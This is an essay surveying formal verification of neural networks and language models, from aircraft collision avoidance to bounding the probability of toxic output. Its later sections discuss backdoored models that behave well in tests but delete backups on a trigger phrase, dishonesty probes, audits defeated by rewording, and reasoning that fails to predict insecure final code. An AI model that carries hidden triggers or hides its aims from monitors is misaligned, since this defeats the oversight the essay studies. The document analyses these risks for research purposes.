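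The safety of the whole system also depends on other agents. The cruise-control proof is correct, but it assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so it doesn't rule out a collision if that car brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 150 with a gap of 10, in the units of the earlier example. The rules allow this because the gap isn't closing. If the front car decelerates at 100 and the car behind starts braking equally hard 0.1 later, the gap would shrink by 0.1 × 150 = 15 before both stopped. That is more than the gap of 10, so they collide.

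Simplifying assumptions like these can make counterexamples more convincing, but they limit what a proof covers. Bak and Tran gave their system perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns, so the collisions they found are hard to attribute to noise or an unlucky manoeuvre. Their proof that the system is safe at high speed depends on the same assumptions, so it may not hold if the intruder turns.

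One reply is that every engineering proof rests on a model. A bridge calculation assumes a strength for the steel and a maximum load, and nobody considers it worthless for that reason. This seems right, but the value of a proof depends on how well someone can check its model, which varies a great deal.

Steel is relatively easy to model because a few measurable quantities determine how it behaves, engineers can test samples under conditions at least as harsh as those in use, and the proof doesn't change how the steel behaves. The braking of a car or the turning of an aircraft is similar, provided the tests include wet roads and worn tyres. People and other controllers are much harder to model because their behaviour depends on far more variables and can change in response to the system. This problem is greater for proposals to verify an AI system against a model of the world at large.

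It often helps to model what another agent can do instead of what it will do. Nobody can predict when a driver will brake, but the strength of the brakes limits how hard. If no car can brake harder than 100, a gap of more than a tenth of the speed is enough in the example above, whatever the driver in front intends. Planning for everything the other agent can do makes a controller more cautious, and sometimes no controller is good enough. Bak and Tran point out that no collision-avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to collide. A safety proof then has to assume something about the intruder's intentions, which no test of the aircraft can confirm.

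## Behaviour that has no formal definition

Bak and Tran could search for collisions because a collision had already been defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Nobody has a comparable definition for "this image shows a dog" or "this answer is harmful". Bollig remarked that such a definition would leave little need for the network, and the remark applies to most uses of learned models.

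Linear arithmetic itself is not what stands in the way. If Dog(x) were a formula that is true of exactly those lists of pixels that show a dog, the property would fit on one line:

for all x, Dog(x) ⇒ N(x) = "dog".

The hard part is defining Dog(x). Every ReLU classifier can be written as a formula in linear arithmetic, so a second classifier D could stand in for Dog(x), and the solver could search for a picture that D accepts and N rejects. An unsat result would prove that N accepts every picture D accepts. N and D could still misclassify the same pictures, and probably would if they were trained on the same photographs. If D is N itself, the property holds for any network, so proving it gives no information about N.

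Existing substitutes are more careful than this, but most of them also use a learned model or a list of examples in place of a formal definition. A proof then covers only what that model or list covers.

### Learned generators

Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's Dist Shift benchmark, in which a generator network takes a handwritten digit and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, and produces a slanted version of the digit. A classifier then labels the result. The verifier treats the two networks as one, holds the original digit fixed and lets the latent variables range over a small ball. The combined network has 792 inputs and an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so presumably only eight numbers vary.

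Each of the benchmark's 64 proofs shows that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can produce from one digit within the ball. The proofs do not establish that the generator can produce every slanted digit people write, or that every image it produces still shows the original digit, so both remain assumptions. The eight refutations are easier to use because the verifier returns latent-variable values that the generator can turn into an image. A person can then look at the image and decide whether the classifier's mistake matters.

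Slanting a picture doesn't require a learned generator. Slanting by an amount s moves row r sideways by s·r pixels. If that comes to 2.3 pixels, each new pixel is 0.7 times the old pixel two places along plus 0.3 times the one three places along. For a fixed picture, every pixel is therefore piecewise linear in s, and linear arithmetic can express the change exactly with a single variable. Slanting is a sensible test case because anyone can compare the generator's images with the formula. The method is more useful for changes that have no formula, such as fog or another person's handwriting, but nobody can check the generator's images that way for those changes.

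The MetaRoom benchmark, designed to verify object recognition while a robot's camera moves, replaces the learned generator with measurements. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute what the camera would see during a small movement, then records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This method assumes that the scan is accurate, which is easier to check than the accuracy of a generator. But the movements are minute, and the examples given are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. The pixel ranges also allow images that no camera position produces, because they let each pixel vary separately when in reality one number, the amount of camera movement, determines them all.

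### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, so the safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. Here the model is Sentence-BERT, and each embedding has 30 numbers. The benchmark has two sets of sentences. In one, people ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that recent EU law requires it to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where bad advice could hurt someone. A small classifier with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters predicts from the embedding whether a sentence belongs to the class that the chatbot must handle with care.

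To build a query, the proposers took a sentence from that class and made variants of it by changing characters, changing words, and having another language model rephrase the whole sentence. Then they embedded all the variants and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around them. The property requires the classifier to give the right class everywhere in the box. Two tools settled every query within 20 seconds, so solvers can handle networks this small. It is harder to say what the 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples mean for sentences.

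Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and three variants landed at (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). The smallest box around them is a square whose corners at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are far from all three. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen variants are close to very few of them. A counterexample in such a corner is a list of 30 numbers, and Sentence-BERT may not map any sentence to it. Some of the 662 counterexamples probably match no sentence, but the verdicts don't show which, and a person can't judge 30 numbers by eye as they could an image of a slanted digit.

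The box can also miss paraphrases. If the 30 coordinates varied independently, a new variant would fall inside the box around n earlier ones with probability

((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰.

The probability is 5% for 20 variants, 55% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises these probabilities, but the formula also assumes that the new variant comes from the same source as the old ones. If a user phrases the question in a way that nobody thought to generate, the coordinates of that phrasing may fall anywhere.

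Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. Changing the size of the box doesn't close the gap. A larger box contains more paraphrases but also more sentences that mean something else, while a smaller one is easier to verify but covers less. Checking whether a new sentence's embedding lies in a verified box helps little, because running the classifier would give the same answer that the proof guarantees. The proof is useful only as a guarantee about sentences nobody has seen yet, and it covers only those whose embeddings fall in the box.

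### Certifying a language model from its input

The safeNLP query leaves out the language model that computes the embeddings. Including a language model is much harder. Such a model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one at random from this distribution, appends it and repeats. So its inputs are discrete and its output is a probability distribution over long texts. Its attention layers also fall outside linear arithmetic, and current models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the competition's transformers.

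*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when every number in the embedded input can change by up to 0.002. The paper certifies that this token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of the 50.

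Zhang and colleagues allow changes that are, by their own calibration, 3 to 7% of what it takes to turn one token into another. The region around a prompt therefore contains no text other than the prompt itself, and running the model on that prompt already gives the answer. Anything else a user types is outside the region. The certificate measures how stable the computation is, which may be useful, but it doesn't show that the model is robust to rewording.

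The bounds for the full model also rest partly on sampling. A complete bound on the error of their approximation exists but is very loose, so in practice they estimate the error from samples and double it. They attacked the certificates on 450 combinations of prompt and radius and found no failures. This is encouraging, but a doubled estimate can still be too low, so these end-to-end results are not proofs, unlike an unsat verdict from a sound verifier.

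Synonyms give a more meaningful region. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 10¹⁴ versions, too many to test individually. A verifier can instead enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex region and bound the network's output over all the regions together. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses this kind of enclosure to certify fairness and toxicity detection in transformers. The proof covers every combination of the listed synonyms, but it assumes that the substitutions preserve meaning. Dictionaries list synonyms without regard to context, so a list may well offer "shore" for "bank" in a sentence about savings. The region also excludes inserted words and changes in word order. NeuralSAT's developers have begun to target larger models with ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal for representing the sets of values that arise inside large GPT models.

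### Bounding what a model will say

Another group of methods covers the many possible answers to a single prompt instead of many inputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the answer is acceptable, as determined by a separate program called the oracle.

Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's private email address. The model begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.80, the address itself with probability 0.15, and something else with probability 0.05. It stops after "Sorry" nine times out of ten, so the answer "Sorry" on its own, which is acceptable, has probability 0.72. Giving the address is a violation, and the remaining 0.13 is unresolved. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.72 and 0.85. If the requirement is 0.9, the model fails it on this prompt however the unresolved answers turn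 out.

BEAVER repeats this, always extending the most probable unresolved beginning. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts per task, limiting answers to 32 tokens on the code and toxicity tasks. They label a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable answer is provably below 0.9, "safe" if it is provably at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise.

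| Model | Parameters | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

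The label "safe" allows up to one toxic answer in ten. Each prompt puts a request inside a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave, so the table gives little information about everyday use. It does show that the method works on models far beyond the reach of any solver. BEAVER certified 279 of Llama's 300 toxicity prompts as risky, while a baseline that samples whole answers certified only 34.

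The method can do this because it runs the model, reads off the probabilities and adds them up, instead of encoding the network as constraints. This takes about two minutes per prompt. The size of the model hardly matters, but the length of the answer does, because the number of likely beginnings grows very quickly with length. An answer of 32 tokens is a sentence or two, while an AI agent may write many thousands of tokens. The bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to other prompts, so Wadhwa and colleagues go back to sampling for statements about many prompts. They find with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of their hostile prompts about private addresses are risky.

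*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. The method shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful answers, collects the harmful answers that result, and adds up their probabilities under the unmodified model. Even a crude shift leaves the bound valid, because it affects only which answers the method finds. The bound can show that a model is dangerous on a prompt but never that it is safe. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) keeps a few selected tokens at each step, merges the rest into one terminal state, and checks properties such as bias and copyright violation on the resulting small tree.

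In all this work, the oracle replaces the missing definition. For toxicity, BEAVER's oracle is Detoxify, a trained classifier, and an answer violates the property if Detoxify scores any prefix of it at 0.5 or more. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. If Detoxify misses a politely worded threat, the bound counts it as acceptable. The check is more reliable for the lists of forbidden email addresses, because an address is either in the answer or not.

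### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

Solvers process a network as a set of constraints with no meaning. Someone who understands how the network works might find a much shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that a person can follow.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, a proof by brute force runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs. Suppose instead that one knows the mechanism: the attention head scores larger numbers higher, and the rest of the network copies whatever the head attends to. Then it is enough to check the 2,016 pairs of different numbers. If the larger number's score is always ahead by at least 5, the largest number in any sequence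 gets at least

1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 98%

of the attention, and one only has to show that the other 2% can't change the answer.

Gross and colleagues constructed 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main problem was noise, the many small components of trained weights that belong to no recognisable mechanism. A proof has to assume the worst case for each component, and these worst-case errors add up even if the components mostly cancel in practice. Layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds are loose for the same reason, and the problem will presumably get worse in larger models.

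These networks had a fully defined task. Compact proofs aim to reduce the computation needed for proving, but like solvers, they can't certify a network's behaviour if nobody can define the correct output.

Later work applies proofs to parts of larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit over 1,280 prompts. The circuit closes quotation marks in a GPT-2-scale model that was substantially modified, with its normalisation steps removed and some attention heads replaced by short programs. The paper states that it aims to check claims about circuits, not to verify whole language models. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to test its answers, but the claims about continuous changes to its internal values need a solver.

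Such checks can correct what interpretability researchers believe about a model. Earlier work had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With a change of 0.0005 per number, they could certify that one head's focus does not move in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the other head in only one. These first-layer certificates are firmer than those for the whole model because they don't use the sampled error estimates.

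### Why proofs about software do not carry over

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported machine-checked security proofs for the compiled code of 123 ordinary software libraries. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes the proved property as freedom from crashes and says that Claude produced a billion lines for the project in Rocq, a system that checks every step of a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how much human effort such work used to take. Now that AI can write proofs on this scale, it seems natural to ask for a proof about the AI itself.

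The first difference is that "doesn't crash" has a definition that works for every library. A program crashes if, for example, it tries to read memory that doesn't belong to it. The second is that programmers write each part of a program for a reason, and a proof can use that reason. For example, a loop that adds up the n entries of a list might count i from 0 to n − 1. The fact that i is always less than n proves that the loop never reads past the end of any list, and the programmer had that fact in mind when writing the loop. Training produces no such facts. It adjusts millions of numbers until the errors are small, and somebody has to discover any resulting regularities afterwards, as Gross and colleagues did for a task that is simple to define.

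One can prove that the program that runs a neural network never crashes, and it would be worth doing. But multiplying matrices never reads past the end of a list, whatever numbers the matrices contain, so the proof would hold for every possible set of weights. It could not distinguish a well-trained model from a malicious one. Anything that distinguishes them has to involve the particular weights and some statement of what they should do.

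Keles warns against reading too much into software proofs as well. He argues that people verify only particular properties of software, and that each claim should list its assumptions. Checking compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but not the description of the processor and the operating system. Even the best-known verified systems, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel, have had bugs. Experts on those projects spent years making sure the properties were worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and nobody can read that many specifications as carefully.

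### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs should nevertheless become the foundation of AI safety. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett and 13 others set out this programme in 2024 and called it "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability, such as less than one failure in a million hours.

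In this programme, the AI can propose a plan or a controller and the verifier can check it, so nobody has to prove things about the weights of a language model. This is much like the backup arrangement for certified controllers, where a small trusted part monitors a large untrusted one. It also suits what AI is now good at, because an AI that can write a billion lines of proof could be made to deliver a proof with every plan.

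Andrew Dickson published one of the best-known criticisms in the same year. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the formal model matches it. The dangers that people fear most from AI, such as an engineered pathogen, involve cells, bodies and societies, and nobody can model those or measure their present state nearly well enough. The certificate for a collision-avoidance system already depends on assumptions about the other pilot, and a certificate that a DNA sequence will harm nobody would depend on assumptions about most of biology.

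The defenders answer that a model need not describe everything. It can cautiously treat whatever it can't predict as possible, and it can cover one domain at a time, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. They add that testing also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated, whereas a proof requires people to write them down, which lets others challenge them.

Both sides seem right about different cases. If harm is a machine state that an engineer can describe, such as an overloaded power line, the programme looks promising, and more so than in 2024, because writing proofs now takes much less work. For an assistant that answers any question from anybody, the safety specification would have to define which answers harm people. That definition is still missing, and making proofs easier to write doesn't supply it. Easier proofs may even make things worse if people come to trust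 certificates whose specifications nobody has examined.

### Honesty and hidden aims

People who worry about advanced AI mostly want to know whether a model is honest and whether it pursues hidden aims. A solver that could instantly settle any query about a model of any size would answer some questions about a language model, but others couldn't be written as queries.

| Question | Can someone write it down today? | What stands in the way |
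|---|---|---|
| Does this prompt produce an email address from a given list? | yes | little, if answers are short |
| Does any prompt of ten tokens produce one? | yes | the search, over about 10⁴⁷ prompts |
| Does any prompt produce a harmful answer? | only through an oracle | the definition, then the search |
| Does the model ever assert what it represents as false? | only through a reading of its internal values | the definition, then size and attention |

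Part of the problem of hidden aims can be stated formally without defining an aim. Suppose a model behaves well in every test but would delete a company's backups on seeing a certain phrase. The tests may not distinguish it from a harmless model, but a proof about all inputs would. The property "no input makes the model issue the command that deletes the backups" can be specified because the command is a fixed string of tokens. The obstacles to proving it are the solver's limits and the model's size. The same method fails for aims that a model could pursue through actions nobody thought to list, each harmless on its own, because excluding those would require a general definition of acceptable behaviour.

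Whether a model is honest depends on what it represents as true as well as what it outputs, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. Researchers can train a probe for this, a weighted sum w·h + b of internal values h that tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Because the probe is linear and VNN-LIB 2.0 allows constraints on hidden values, someone could write the property "if the probe is negative, the model doesn't assert the statement". The imaginary solver could prove or refute this property. But the result would be about the probe, which was trained on examples of true and false sentences, and nobody knows what value it would give if the model represented a falsehood in some other way.

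Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* how unstable such readings can be. They study small interpretable networks that each stand in for one layer of a language model and express that layer's state as a short list of features with labels such as "pathogen" or "workplace". In their example, an auditor reads the features for a sentence about growing a dangerous culture and blocks the request. After a slight rewording, the strongest features suggest office culture, and the auditor allows the request. Replacing a single word with a synonym left, on average over the layers, only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place for one GPT-2 stand-in and about 17 for one Gemma 2 2B stand-in.

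They then used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can deviate from the layer it replaces. Training with the verifier in the loop cut that bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to rewording, as its predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. The proofs also treat one layer at a time and start from regions built around observed internal values, because verifiers can't yet propagate a set of reworded inputs through the whole model.

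Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers seems to be an easier way to detect hidden aims, but it relies on the answer following from that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether it does. For two models, they took pieces of reasoning in which the drafted code passed the security check, and bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have approved these cases, but in 22% of them for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer provably had a more than 10% chance of containing insecure code.
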